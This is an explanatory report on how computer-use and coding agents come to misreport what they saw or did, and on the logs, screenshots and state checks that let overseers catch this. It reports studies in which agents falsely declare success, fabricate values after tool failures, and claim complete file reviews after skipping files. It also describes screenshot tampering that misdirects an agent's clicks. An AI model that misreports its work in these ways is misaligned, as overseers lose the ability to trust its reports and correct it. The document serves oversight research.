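# When AI Agents Misreport What They See: How Overseers Can Check

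## What the agent sees, what it reports, and what the overseer receives

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a computer through the same interface a person would, using screenshots to decide where to click, what to type and when to scroll. It runs on a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. Someone gives the agent a task in ordinary language, such as "put this desk lamp in my cart and stop before paying". The agent works through the task step by step, then writes a message about how it went. Some robots run on the same kind of model, using camera images instead of screenshots.

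The overseer, the person responsible for catching and correcting the agent's errors, often has little to go on besides that message. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, observe that when an agent edits files and runs commands for developers, they rarely follow each action, so the agent's report often becomes the primary account of the work. People who send an agent on an errand in a browser are probably in the same position, because they delegated the errand to save attention and would save little if they watched every click.

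### One turn of the loop

The model interacts with the computer only through the tool layer, the software that captures screenshots, carries out clicks and reports results back to the model. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 open-source agents and split each cycle into four phases: observe, decide, act, and receive feedback.

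To observe, the tool layer captures a screenshot, an accessibility tree, or both. An accessibility tree is a structured text description of the elements on a screen, supplied by the operating system or browser, with entries along the lines of "button, Search". Of the 40 agents, 58% relied on screenshots alone, 15% on structural descriptions alone, and the rest combined them. Each leaves things out. Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, a guide for developers, lists content that often has no useful entry in the tree, such as embedded video and interfaces drawn on a canvas. A screenshot misses whatever lies below the fold or behind another window, and it may lose detail on the way to the model. By the resizing formula in the sample code of Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a 3840 by 2160 screen shrinks to about 1430 by 804, which keeps roughly one pixel in seven. (The model can ask for a zoomed image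 of one region, if the developer has built that in.)

A raw observation is a screenshot, video frame or sensor reading as captured, before the agent describes it. The state is how things actually are, whether or not anything displays it. A shopping cart's state is probably a record on the shop's server, and the number on the cart icon is a display of that record that may be out of date.

The model then receives the observation along with the instruction and the history so far, and writes an action, such as a click at certain coordinates. It often adds a sentence or two about what is on the screen and what it is doing. This running account is the narration. The tool layer performs the click and sends back a result. For most actions, according to Anthropic, a short text such as "OK" is enough. That "OK" confirms that the tool layer ran the click, but not how the page responded. To find that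 out, the model needs a fresh observation, and Anthropic warns that its model Claude "sometimes acts as if its actions succeeded" without checking.

The loop ends when the model replies in text and requests no further action. Its closing statement of what it found or completed is the final report. Anthropic's sample code treats the task as complete once the agent stops, and nothing in the basic loop checks the state to confirm that the task was done. A developer can add such a check. In one OpenAI example, the agent fills in a form to create a visitor badge, and the script then reads the page directly and raises an error if the badge is missing.

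A robot works in the same kind of loop, with fewer aids. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes VIGIL, a test that runs in simulated houses. At each step the agent gets one first-person camera image, and it can move, interact with an object or file a closing report. It gets no map and no signal that an action worked. Chen and colleagues withheld success signals because an agent that received them could produce correct reports just by repeating them. VIGIL can check each report against the hidden state because the house is a simulation. A real kitchen has no accessibility tree and usually no database that records whether the lamp is on.

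### Three places where the chain can break

So the words reach the overseer at the end of a chain:

state → raw observation → the model's reading → words

Any of the arrows can fail. In a capture break, the raw observation does not match the state. In a reading break, the observation is accurate but the model misinterprets it. In a reporting break, the model has read the observation correctly, or has not looked at all, and its report does not match the information it had.

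Suppose a user asks for a particular desk lamp, and the agent ends its run by reporting "The item is in the cart" when the cart is empty. This can happen when the agent clicks "Add to cart" and the page changes the number on the cart icon from 0 to 1 before the shop's server has answered. The tool layer takes its screenshot while the icon shows 1. A second later the server replies that the lamp has sold out and the number drops back to 0, but the tool layer doesn't take another screenshot. This is a capture break. Better image reading would not have prevented the error, because the model read the screenshot correctly and reported what it showed.

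Agents can misreport what they see for many reasons. Shao and colleagues confirmed 335 failures at the tool layer in the 40 agents they studied. The display can also mislead. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026), which compares agents that work through the screen with agents that work through typed commands, describes runs in which the workflow looked complete on screen but the saved files failed the check.

Suppose instead that the click lands a few pixels off, on a heart-shaped icon next to the button. The page shows a banner, "Saved to your list", and the cart icon still shows 0. The screenshot is accurate and legible, but a reading break occurs when the model mistakes the banner for a cart confirmation and writes "The item is in the cart."

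The model can also read a page correctly and misreport it later. Suppose the user wants nine items, including a lamp. The model clicks in the right place, the page shows "Out of stock", and the model's note at that step mentions that the lamp is unavailable. Thirty steps later, the model goes down the list for its final report and writes next to the lamp, "The item is in the cart."

A blunter reporting failure occurs when the agent reports a result without checking the screen. For example, it clicks, receives an "OK" from the tool layer, and reports that the item is in the cart without requesting another screenshot. The report might still be true. Yang and colleagues allow for this by defining unfaithful reporting to cover both false claims and claims that the agent's own records do not support. They note that an unsupported claim is not necessarily false.

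The distinction between reading and reporting appears to be real, because there is decent evidence that models can pick up a fact from an image and still give an answer that contradicts it. *Seeing is not Enough* (2026) formally defines two kinds of failure. Let $e(I)$ be the evidence a model extracts from an image $I$. In a perceptual failure, $e(I)$ lacks the fact that decides the question. In a process failure, $e(I)$ contains that fact, but the answer differs from the one that sound reasoning from $e(I)$ would give.

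Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, looked for this second pattern in the internal activity of ten vision-language models. They showed the models pictures of objects with altered properties, such as a blue banana, and the models sometimes answered "yellow". Simple classifiers applied to the models' early internal activity could recover the true colour almost as accurately in those cases as when the model answered correctly. The association between bananas and yellow overrode the visual information at a later stage, so the error can be explained without assuming any intention.

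If an outside classifier can recover "blue" from a network, that does not quite show that the model had read "blue" in any sense that matters for an overseer. The boundary between reading and reporting inside the network is partly a matter of convention, but it still matters for repairs. *To See or To Please* (2026) separates failures by the stage at which use of the image went wrong, because retraining the component that processes images is the wrong fix for a model that registers the evidence and then overrides it.

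### Misperception, misreport and deception

A misreport is a narration or final report that does not match the state or the raw observation, whatever the cause, intentional or not. Every lamp run that leaves the cart empty ends in a misreport. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), an analysis of user complaints, found that agents gave wrong accounts of their actions, environment, tools and sources. Wrong accounts of actions were by far the most common.

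Misreports can result from misperception or deception, but deception requires much more evidence to establish. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, reserve the term "strategic deception" for systematic attempts to cause a false belief in someone in order to bring about some outcome. This excludes mistakes, hallucinations, and even known falsehoods stated without an aim to deceive. Their scale, borrowed from the study of animals, distinguishes an opossum that misleads predators by reflexively playing dead from a poker player who bluffs because of how the bluff will affect an opponent's beliefs.

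To tell these apart, Smith and colleagues recommend changing the circumstances and seeing whether the behaviour changes too. For the lamp, one could run the task again with a clear indication that the user will open the cart straight afterwards. If the false sentence disappears only when a check is coming, deception becomes a more serious possibility. If it appears regardless, a habit of ending on good news is the more likely explanation. Neither a single transcript nor the topic of the claim is enough to settle this. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) lists false statements about the world, about sources and about a model's own confidence among those that can arise with or without a goal behind them.

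*HalluClear* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) judges an agent against the best it could have done with the information it had, so it doesn't count an error caused by the capture break as the model's mistake. That seems right for someone training the model, but the person with the empty cart needs to compare the agent's report with the actual state of the cart.

The agent reports the same six-word sentence in every run, so the overseer cannot tell from it where the error arose. Asking the agent to explain itself may help, but the explanation comes from the same source and may repeat the error. Even in VIGIL, where the evaluators can see the hidden state, Chen and colleagues decline to infer an internal cause from a wrong report.

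### What reaches the overseer

The trajectory is the stored sequence of an agent's observations and actions in one run. Overseers rarely get all of it. They get the trace, which is the part of the run that the product shows them, and which breaks they can notice depends on what it contains.

| What the overseer has | Capture break | Reading break | Reporting break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final report only | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden, unless the report contradicts itself |
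| Step summaries | Usually hidden | Usually hidden | Visible if a step contradicts the final report |
| Screenshots linked to steps | Hidden, unless another screenshot disagrees | Visible if the right image is there and legible | Visible if the right image is there and legible |
| Live view of the screen | Visible if the screen corrects itself while someone watches | Visible to an attentive watcher | Visible if the watcher compares the report with the screen |
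| Direct access to the machine or account | Visible | Visible | Visible |

Step summaries are the agent's own account of what it did. They help in the out-of-stock run because an earlier note contradicts the final report. In the wish-list run, they would probably read "clicked Add to cart, confirmation appeared", which matches the final report. The model's reasoning text might reveal a little more, but Anthropic's current models leave it out unless the developer asks for a summary.

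Screenshots would show the wish-list banner to anyone who looked at them. Microsoft's Copilot Studio provides a step-by-step log with reasoning messages and a screenshot for each action. But Microsoft cautions that when the product asks a person to review a possible safety problem, the screenshot shown may not contain the content that triggered the request, because the trigger can be an earlier input or several pieces of context together. A link to the page is even weaker evidence. *HANSEL* (2026) notes that someone who follows the link may see a different page, without the sorting and filters the agent had applied.

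A live view also shows when things change, so a person watching the cart icon could see it fall from 1 back to 0 after the agent's screenshot. But some live views are themselves reconstructions. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry describes that product's desktop view as an abstracted representation of the windows and the activity in them. The record can also have gaps. ChatGPT agent lets the user take over the browser, and OpenAI states that it captures no screenshots during that time. This protects passwords, but it also leaves no images for checking that part of the run later.

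With direct access, the overseer opens the cart. As long as the cart has not changed in the meantime, this catches the false sentence in all the runs, because it bypasses the whole chain. It doesn't show the cause, since an empty cart looks the same after a screenshot taken too early, a misread banner or a careless summary. Anyone who wants to fix the agent therefore needs the screenshots and the narration too. The cart's contents are attested evidence, which is read from the state independently of the agent's account, while the agent's sentence is asserted evidence, which rests on the agent's own claims.

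A reviewer who has only asserted evidence can check whether the account is consistent, which will catch some reporting breaks. This check cannot establish that the account is true, because a capture break or a reading break early in a run gives every later sentence the same wrong premise, and the sentences then agree with one another. More detail doesn't help much if all of it is based on the same misread banner.

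The point has a simple form in probability. For the lamp,

odds(in cart, given the report) = odds(in cart) × P(report | in cart) / P(report | not in cart)

If an agent ends every run with "The item is in the cart", the fraction on the right equals 1, and reading the sentence should not change the overseer's confidence. The report is informative only to the extent that the agent withholds it after failures. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied false success, in which an agent's final report claims completion but the environment's state shows otherwise. In one of its two test environments, agents used confident closing language whether or not their actions had succeeded, and the AI models judging the runs treated that language as evidence of completion.

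Human readers can also be misled by a reasonable explanation. In a case that Yang and colleagues reproduce, a developer complained that a program kept failing because its database tables were missing. The agent added code to create the tables and explained that this ensured they would exist before anything queried them. The edit was real and the explanation made sense, but it was wrong because the routine discarded every database command it was given, since each one began with a comment. The developer learned that something was wrong by restarting the server and getting the same errors.

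## Finding faults in screenshots and tool feedback

Some misreports begin before the model interprets anything, because the screen capture fails or the tool layer falsely reports success. The most detailed evidence on these faults comes from Shao and colleagues, who examined 40 open-source agents. They narrowed about 2,000 issue reports on the agents' GitHub pages to 208 candidates. For closed issues, they relied on the developers' discussions and fixes. For open issues, they built 62 tasks from the complaints and ran each one 20 times, recording the screen, the agent's actions and the tools' replies. They kept the 99 candidates for which several kinds of evidence pointed to the same mistake in the tool layer. They then looked for each mistake in the other 39 agents, counting a match only after reproducing the failure. This brought the total to 335 defects, which they released as a library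 called MALVA.

About 70% of the library comes from a search for mistakes the researchers already knew about. These cases are good evidence that the same mistakes recur in unrelated projects, but they don't give a failure rate for a typical run. People are also less likely to report failures that are hard to notice, so the library probably undercounts them.

By phase, 88 of the failures arose while the agent observed the screen, 104 while it decided what to do next, 82 while it acted and 61 while it received feedback. Shao and colleagues name three root causes, and the counts follow the phases exactly:

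- **State representation** (the 88 observation failures): the tool layer gives the model evidence that is missing, wrong or out of date.
- **State transition** (the 186 failures in deciding and acting): the software moves on to a step that is invalid or not ready, such as repeating a click that changes nothing.
- **Synchronisation** (the 61 feedback failures): the status that comes back doesn't match the live interface.

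In 119 cases, more than a third of the library, the agent did the wrong thing and nothing stopped the run. An overseer who waits for a crash or an error message would miss all of these.

### Clicks that land somewhere else

UI-TARS-desktop is an open-source agent that operates a desktop computer. In one case, a user asked it to send a greeting on WhatsApp. The agent shrank its own window to a small transparent status panel that stayed on top of all other windows. The panel didn't cover the text field, so the agent was able to type the greeting. The model then found the send button in the screenshot and gave its coordinates, but the operating system delivered the click to the topmost window at that point, which was the agent's own panel, and the message was never sent. The screenshot showed the button's location correctly but not which window would receive a click there.

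Another desktop agent, Clevrr-Computer, has a function that is meant to return the screen size to the model, but it always returns 1920 x 1080. On a 2560 x 1440 display, the model would place the centre of the screen at (960, 540) instead of (1280, 720). Unless something rescales the coordinates, a click meant for the centre would land too high and too far left.

AppAgent, which operates phones, numbers the elements on the screen and lets the model pick one. In one run, the model tried to tap element 70 when the tool layer had found only 66 elements. This was arguably the model's mistake, though the tool layer was also at fault for passing the number on without checking it. This is the least worrying of these cases because the software raised an error.

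An agent can also wrongly report that something is absent when it has seen only part of a page. The web agent SeeAct was looking for a table column named "topics", which it could have reached by scrolling sideways. The tool layer supplied only the visible part of the table, so the agent repeatedly concluded that nothing matched and then stopped. An overseer who reads "not found" should check how much of the page the agent was given.

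*AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how everyday disruptions affect agents' success rates. It added nine kinds of disruption, including pop-ups, resolution changes and lost network connections, to OSWorld, a widely used set of 369 desktop tasks. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the best existing model tested, completed 24.2% of tasks on undisturbed screens, 10.3% with pop-ups and 11.7% after resolution changes. It sometimes clicked on a pop-up even when the button it needed was visible. When something else closed a window or opened a menu, agents often mistook the change for a result of their own last action, which can easily lead to a false statement in their narration.

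The benchmark measures task success, so it doesn't show how often the agents misreported. The models are also weak by the standards of late 2026, so the size of the drop is more informative than the scores. Sun and colleagues then retrained the model and added a second one to describe every change on the screen. Success rose to 21.5% with pop-ups but reached only 12.5% after resolution changes. I think wrong coordinates should be fixed in the tool layer, since watching the screen more carefully barely helps.

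### Screens that change while the model is thinking

The screen can change while the model is choosing an action. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured the gap between screenshot and action on ten OSWorld tasks with Claude Opus 4.6. The gap averaged 6.5 seconds and ranged from 3.2 to 13.2 seconds.

A web page can change in the seconds between an agent's screenshot and its click. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, give an example from the Forbes homepage, where an advertisement loads late and covers the spot the agent has already decided to click. They tested ten open-source agents on nine constructed pages and five real websites, and every agent failed on at least one type of change. Three agents that select page elements by identity instead of position coped with shifting layouts. All ten failed when a price or stock level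 changed, or when a one-time code expired. In one test, the user wants a ticket if it costs at most $600. The agent sees $500, the page refreshes to $700, and the agent clicks "buy". If it then reported a purchase at $500, the report would match its screenshot but give the wrong price.

Knowing that an agent was slow doesn't show what went wrong. Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, separate four moments: the interface changes, a new observation reaches the agent's software, the software commits to an action, and the application receives it. With those four times in a log, an investigator can tell apart four faults:

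- **Missed:** the relevant evidence disappeared before the agent observed it.
- **Stale:** a newer observation had arrived before the commitment, but the agent used an older one.
- **Invalidated:** the action was right at commitment and wrong by the time it arrived.
- **Late:** the action arrived after the opportunity had closed.

In one experiment, an agent had to click a moving balloon. At speeds from 4 to 16 pixels per second, its clicks always missed when aimed with the first image and always hit when aimed with the latest image available before it committed to the click, with no difference in response time. Asking the model to decide again could make things worse if the balloon kept moving. At 2 pixels per second the original click always hit, but the second decision took so long that the new click always missed. When the balloon jumped once and then stayed put, deciding again worked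 in 99 of 100 trials. Most shop pages probably resemble the single jump, so deciding again is a reasonable default for them.

Jiang and colleagues built a check that runs just before each action. A script records any changes to the page while the model generates its next action. If there are any, it cancels the action and alerts the user. In one agent that had failed every type of test, the check stopped all the failures and cut the time in which the page could change undetected from about 10 seconds to 0.13 seconds. Adding a warning about page updates to the agent's instructions made no measurable difference. Harmless changes, such as an advertisement refreshing, can also trigger the alert.

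### The visual confused deputy

*Visual Confused Deputy* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) argues that acting on a misperceived screen is a security problem as well as a performance problem. A "confused deputy" is a program that inadvertently misuses its permissions. In the visual version, the model selects one element to click, but its coordinates fall on another. If the agent has permission to delete accounts, a click meant for "Dismiss" can delete one.

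An agent may click the wrong place for three reasons. The model may misread an accurate screenshot, the screen may change before the click, or someone may tamper with the screenshot. An attacker can do this by controlling the software that passes the image from the display to the model. The model then makes a reasonable choice based on a false image, and the result looks like an ordinary misclick. If the log stores the altered image, it will support the agent's account, so it matters who captures the image for the log.

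Asking the model to double-check its own click doesn't help much, because it uses the same image and the same perception. Liu and colleagues instead put a check outside the agent. It compares a crop of the area around the click with examples of permitted and restricted buttons, and the agent's stated reason with examples of permitted and restricted intentions. On 260 screenshots from professional software, the best version caught 87.4% of simulated wrong clicks and blocked 11.2% of correct ones. At that rate, a task with 50 correct clicks would have five or six of them blocked. The check also ignores what the agent types, and it can't catch errors caused by an outdated screenshot if the crop comes from that same screenshot.

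### Success messages that aren't true

In the MALVA library, the web agent gemini-browser declared a file-saving task done when it had not written the file. The software accepted the claim without requiring evidence that the file existed. The agent cua has a timing fault. Its tool returns success for a key press before the operating system has finished drawing the result, so the next screenshot still shows the old screen.

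Models handle a declared failure much better than a hidden one. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that had to look up values such as account balances but always received an unusable reply. An answer counted as dishonest if it asserted something the reply couldn't support or invented a reason for withholding the value. Under the standard prompt, the model never answered dishonestly when the reply carried an error status, but 45.3% of its answers were dishonest when the status was "ok" and the value was redacted. The rate across all failure types was 14.1%, and it fell to 0.87% when the prompt required the model to write a line reading OK or FAILED before its answer.

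Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, found a similar pattern in 2,100 runs with deliberately faulty tools. Agents gave confident wrong answers in 38.3% of runs when tools returned partial data, and in 15.3% when the system denied permission. One agent reported total revenue of 32,000 instead of 48,750 after a tool returned only half the rows. Kaynar and colleagues count this as fabrication. That seems harsh, since the agent added up its rows correctly, but the wrong total misleads the reader as much as an invented one would.

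Both experiments used files, databases and other data tools, so the percentages may not carry over to agents that work from screenshots, but the practical lesson probably does. A tool that has only sent a click should return "click sent, result not checked", and keep "success" for results it has confirmed. Bad feedback can be worse than no feedback. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) found that agents did worse with persistently misleading evidence than the same agents did with none.

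### Tracing a fault through the log

Start from the result that is wrong, such as the missing lamp, and find the action that should have produced it. For that action, compare the entries in this order:

1. The screenshot the model used and its capture time, against the time the application received the action and anything that changed in between.
2. The screen size the tool layer gave the model, against the real size.
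3. The element the model chose, against the element or window that received the action.
4. The tool's exact reply, against the first settled screenshot afterwards and, where possible, the state itself.

| Fault | What the log shows | Check before acting | Check after acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlay | Correct coordinates, but another window received the click | Find out what is topmost at that point | Look for the effect, such as the sent message in the chat |
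| Wrong screen size | Misses that grow with distance from the top-left corner | Compare the reported size with the real one | Confirm that the intended element responded |
| Stale screen | A change between capture and click | Compare the target and any deciding value with a fresh capture | Read the price or status again |
| Nonexistent target | A number or name absent from the element list | Reject the action and return an error | Confirm that the agent received the error |
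| False success | "Success" with no matching change | Define what evidence will count as success | Wait for the screen to settle, then look for that evidence |

If all the comparisons agree and the report is still wrong, the model probably misread a good screenshot or misreported what it had read.

*Auto-waiting*, a documentation page for the browser-automation tool Playwright, lists checks that developers can use before a click. Exactly one element must match, and it must be visible, enabled, no longer moving and not behind something that would capture the click. If these conditions aren't met within a time limit, the action fails with an error. A "force" option skips the overlay test, so it is worth searching an agent's code for it. The checks also don't detect whether a price has changed.

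*Don't Act Blindly* (2026) checks the result of a click by having the agent write down the screen change it expects, then state at the next step whether the action worked. *EchoPath* (2026) compares screenshots from before and after each step and labels the step succeeded, progressed, pending or blocked. It labels a step blocked if the screen hasn't changed. But with a fault like cua's, the screen may look unchanged only because the screenshot was taken too soon, and an agent that tries again could place an order twice.

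Someone with access to the source code can also look for faults before the agent runs. Shao and colleagues built a checker, MALVAGUARD, that searches code for risky operations with no safeguard nearby. In the web agent skyvern, for example, it found a function that performs an action and immediately returns "completed" without looking at the page again. On 20 further applications, it reported 150 defects, of which 86 were real (57.3% precision). It missed 26 of the 112 known defects (76.8% recall), so an agent can pass the scan and still have faults. The checker did best when the missing safeguard belonged right beside the risky operation, and worse on wrong click targets and actions sent before the interface was ready, where the relevant code is often spread over several files.

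## Recognising when the model misreads or invents what it sees

Even with an accurate, up-to-date screenshot, the model may misread something on the screen, miss what changed since the last screenshot, or describe something it never looked at. Comparing the agent's account with the screenshot can expose a misreading. An overseer also has to check whether the agent captured a relevant screenshot, because without one there is nothing to compare.

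### Four ways to misread a screen

Jin and colleagues built HalluClear's list of errors from the failures of existing agents on public collections of phone tasks. It has eight types. Four are errors of reasoning, such as ignoring an instruction, and four are errors of perception:

| Error | What the model gets wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Screen state | The condition of the screen as a whole | Three digits of a PIN are already in, and the agent decides that the third digit comes next |
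| Element existence | Whether something is there at all | The agent tries to click a "back arrow" in an empty corner |
| Element attribute | What a real element looks like, does or responds to | The agent taps the icon beside a brightness slider instead of moving the slider |
| Element relation | How elements stand to each other or to the screen | The agent picks the wrong calendar cell for "8pm" and "Sunday, May 5th" |

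The misread banner in the lamp example would probably be an attribute error, because the banner was there but the model got its meaning wrong. Jin and colleagues also count overlooked elements as attribute errors. If an agent reports that a page has no export button when it has one, they infer that the model came across the button and failed to recognise it. An overseer can't confirm this inference from a screenshot, but can check that the button is there.

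The narration sometimes helps to narrow down the cause. In one case, an agent meant to press the "Layers" button on a map but clicked elsewhere on it. The agent had correctly described the button's shape in its narration, so the model had evidently recognised the button, and the fault lay either in locating it or in turning the decision into a click. In a similar case without such a description, Jin and colleagues left open all three explanations, including that the model had failed to recognise its target.

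### Judging an agent on the information it had

An action counts as hallucinated in HalluClear when the model prefers it to a clearly better one that the available information supported. That information, $\tilde{s}$, consists of the instruction, the current screenshot and the history of the run. If $a$ is the action the model took and $a^*$ is the best action possible given $\tilde{s}$, two conditions must hold:

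$$\pi(a \mid \tilde{s}) > \pi(a^* \mid \tilde{s}) \quad \text{and} \quad Q(\tilde{s}, a^*) - Q(\tilde{s}, a) > \delta$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability the model assigns to an action, $Q$ is the expected result of taking that action and then continuing as well as the information allows, and $\delta$ is a margin that allows for harmless differences. Nobody can compute $a^*$ for a real application, so Jin and colleagues rely on human experts who see only what the agent saw. Under this rule, an agent that clicks a back arrow on the page is correct even if the reference answer was the phone's own back command.

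A hallucination rate based on this rule doesn't measure how often the model misreports what it sees, though, because the rule scores actions rather than the sentences an overseer reads. Suppose the model writes that a page lists three flights when it lists five, and then clicks the right flight. The labelling rules would count that step as free of fatal hallucination because the mistake didn't affect the decision, but the user may still read "three flights" in the report.

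Jin and colleagues used vision-language models as judges to measure error rates across many agent responses. They first tested the judges by labelling a set of responses themselves, with up to three error types each, and counting how often a judge's label matched one of theirs. Of the three judges they chose, Gemini 3 Flash matched in 81.4% of cases, Seed-1.8 in 68.8% and Qwen3-VL in 60.0%. The three did better on the easier question of whether a response contained any serious hallucination, and were right in 89.8%, 78.7% and 76.0% of cases respectively.

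These scores may overstate the judges' accuracy. When several judges kept failing on the same case, the annotators reviewed it and added the judges' label to the answer key if they all found it reasonable. The judges also received a reference answer for each step, which an overseer usually wouldn't have. Seed-1.8 matched the labels on 73.6% of one annotator's cases but only 52.5% of another's, so either the cases or the labelling varied considerably.

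Gemini 3 Flash found hallucinations in 57.5% of responses from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose model, and in 54.5% from GUI-Owl-7B and 41.3% from UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which specialise in operating interfaces. Seed-1.8 found them in only 39.0% of the same GUI-Owl responses. All of these figures include reasoning errors, and retraining reduced them to between 21% and 26%. They come from small models on questions that Jin and colleagues selected as error-prone, so they are a poor guide to ordinary use. The pattern of errors is probably more informative. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had most trouble with relations between elements, while UI-TARS made fewer perception errors but disregarded its instructions more often.

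### Missing what changed between screens

An agent that reports "The file is now saved" is claiming that something changed, and the visible evidence for that change can be tiny. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (Pillai, Nayak and Chen, 2026) points out that a saved document and an unsaved one may differ by a single character in the title bar. The researchers recorded people doing office work on Linux computers and made 2,013 test items from the recordings, discarding any item without one defensible answer.

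In 463 of the items, the model gets three shuffled screenshots and has to put them in chronological order. In 105 of those, one screenshot comes from a different recording, and the model has to exclude it without being warned that it is there. Random answers would be right 8.3% of the time. The best of eight models, Gemini 3.6 Flash, got 65.1% of the ordinary items right and 65.7% of those with a stray screenshot.

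Claude Opus 4.8 had a more lopsided result, picking out the stray screenshot in 97.1% of cases but getting the whole item right in only 51.4%. Ordering the remaining two screenshots at random would have given about 48.6%. So the model was very good at telling which task a screenshot belonged to, but barely better than chance at telling which of two screenshots came first. An agent with this weakness could recognise the right document and still mistake an old view of it for the new one. GLM-4.6V and MiniMax M3 often just repeated the order in which they had received the images, which accounted for 38% to 46% of their failures.

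The remaining 1,550 items show the screen before and after a single action, and the model has to identify the action. Models recognised clicks well, but the best model named the exact keys for only 46.4% of keyboard commands.

Pillai and colleagues ran these tests in July 2026, when leading agents already completed more than 85% of tasks on a verified version of OSWorld. Agents evidently don't need a good sense of before and after to complete most tasks. One likely reason is that an agent normally gets its screenshots in order, along with a list of its own actions, and this is often enough. The weakness matters when an action has failed and only the screenshots show it. The benchmark contains no written reports, so it doesn't measure how often the weakness leads to a misreport.

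Giving the model more screenshots doesn't help much by itself. In *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026) used an AI judge to label GPT-5.4-mini's failures on OSWorld, and the judge could give a failure more than one label. In 73.1% of failures, the model had misread the visible screen, for example by taking a closed menu for an open one or assuming a list was already sorted. In 82.6%, it had misunderstood the task or its own progress, which includes assuming a failed action had worked.

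Choi and colleagues then added full screenshots from earlier, related tasks to the model's input. Misreadings fell only to 69.6%, and the share of failures in which a click missed its target rose from 27.5% to 36.1%. Small crops of the region an action had affected worked much better, cutting misreadings by 37.3 percentage points. A person comparing two screenshots could likewise look first at the part of the screen the action should have changed.

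### Describing an image that isn't there

A model can also describe a picture that it never received. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about images in 20 fields without supplying the images or saying they were missing. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all from 2025. On average, each model described visual details with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. When the prompt included extra instructions that evaluators commonly add, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

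Asadi and colleagues call these descriptions mirages, to distinguish them from hallucinations in which a model adds a false detail to a real picture. The mirages included specific details, such as licence plates, expiry dates and nodules in a brain scan. In one test, they asked Gemini 3 Pro to make a diagnosis from five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without providing any images. It often answered "normal", but it named a disease more often, and the frequent diagnoses included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment, so a user whose photo failed to upload could still get a diagnosis.

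The answers were also often right. Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six standard image benchmarks, with and without the images, and calculated a ratio:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

The models averaged 70% to 80%, and individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones towards the top. Some of this is luck, because the ratio doesn't subtract what random guessing would score on multiple-choice questions. Luck can't explain the results of a small text-only model trained on a chest X-ray benchmark with the images removed. It used patterns in the questions to beat all the leading image models on questions it had not seen before, and it outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

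The descriptions looked like real ones because the models seldom mentioned that they were working from clues in the question. They described an image that would justify their chosen answer. A model can learn the style of such descriptions without seeing anything, and some of the text-only model's explanations were indistinguishable from the reference explanations. Asadi and colleagues conclude that neither a model's accuracy scores nor its written reasoning can reveal whether it used the image.

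The tests did not include computer-use agents. But an agent's input contains plenty of text from which it could guess the next screen, including the task, the previous steps and an "OK" from the tool layer. After a click on "Add to cart", the obvious guess is a cart confirmation, so an agent could easily describe one even if the screenshot is missing or blank.

Someone who can rerun the model can test whether it used the screenshot by sending the same text without it. If the description stays the same, the original description is not evidence that the model used the image. The prompt shouldn't mention that the image is missing, because that changes the behaviour being tested. GPT-5.1 did markedly worse when Asadi and colleagues told it there was no image and asked it to guess than when they left the image out silently. Another test is to change one crucial detail in the screenshot, such as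 making a cart icon show 0 instead of 1, and check whether the description changes to match.

### Reporting on files that the agent never opened

An agent may also look at only some of the material but report as if it had seen all of it. The best measurements of this come from reviews of files rather than screens. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, a test in which 12 coding agents review a folder of files. The five scenarios include a security audit of a billing service and a check of mathematical proofs before sign-off. Each model could take in all the files at once, and the prompts asked the agents to report how they had scoped the review.

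A file counted as touched if a single line unique to it appeared in the output of the agent's tools. Among runs that touched every file by this generous standard, 17.8% read less than half of the lines.

Even so, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the report either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. Every model did this in more than half of its incomplete runs, from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. Each scenario also contained between one and four planted defects, which the agents often missed:

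| Run | Number of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 152 | 76.8% |
| Skipped files and didn't mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |

When agents falsely claimed completeness, they missed defects about 1.8 times as often as when they touched every file. They missed defects most often when they admitted a gap, but the admission did warn the reader that work remained. The table doesn't cleanly measure how skipping files affects missed defects, because the percentages pool scenarios of different difficulty and admissions were more common in the proof review, where defects were hard to find. Comparing by lines read is more direct. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they hadn't.

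Smyth and colleagues also required some agents to delegate parts of the review to other agents. Coverage improved, but when a review was still incomplete, the agents did not disclose this in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

Smyth and colleagues deliberately made the scenarios demanding. They refined them mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, and simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. Serious cases seem to be much rarer in ordinary work. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce and found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2%. That figure excludes milder cases, so it doesn't contradict the earlier one.

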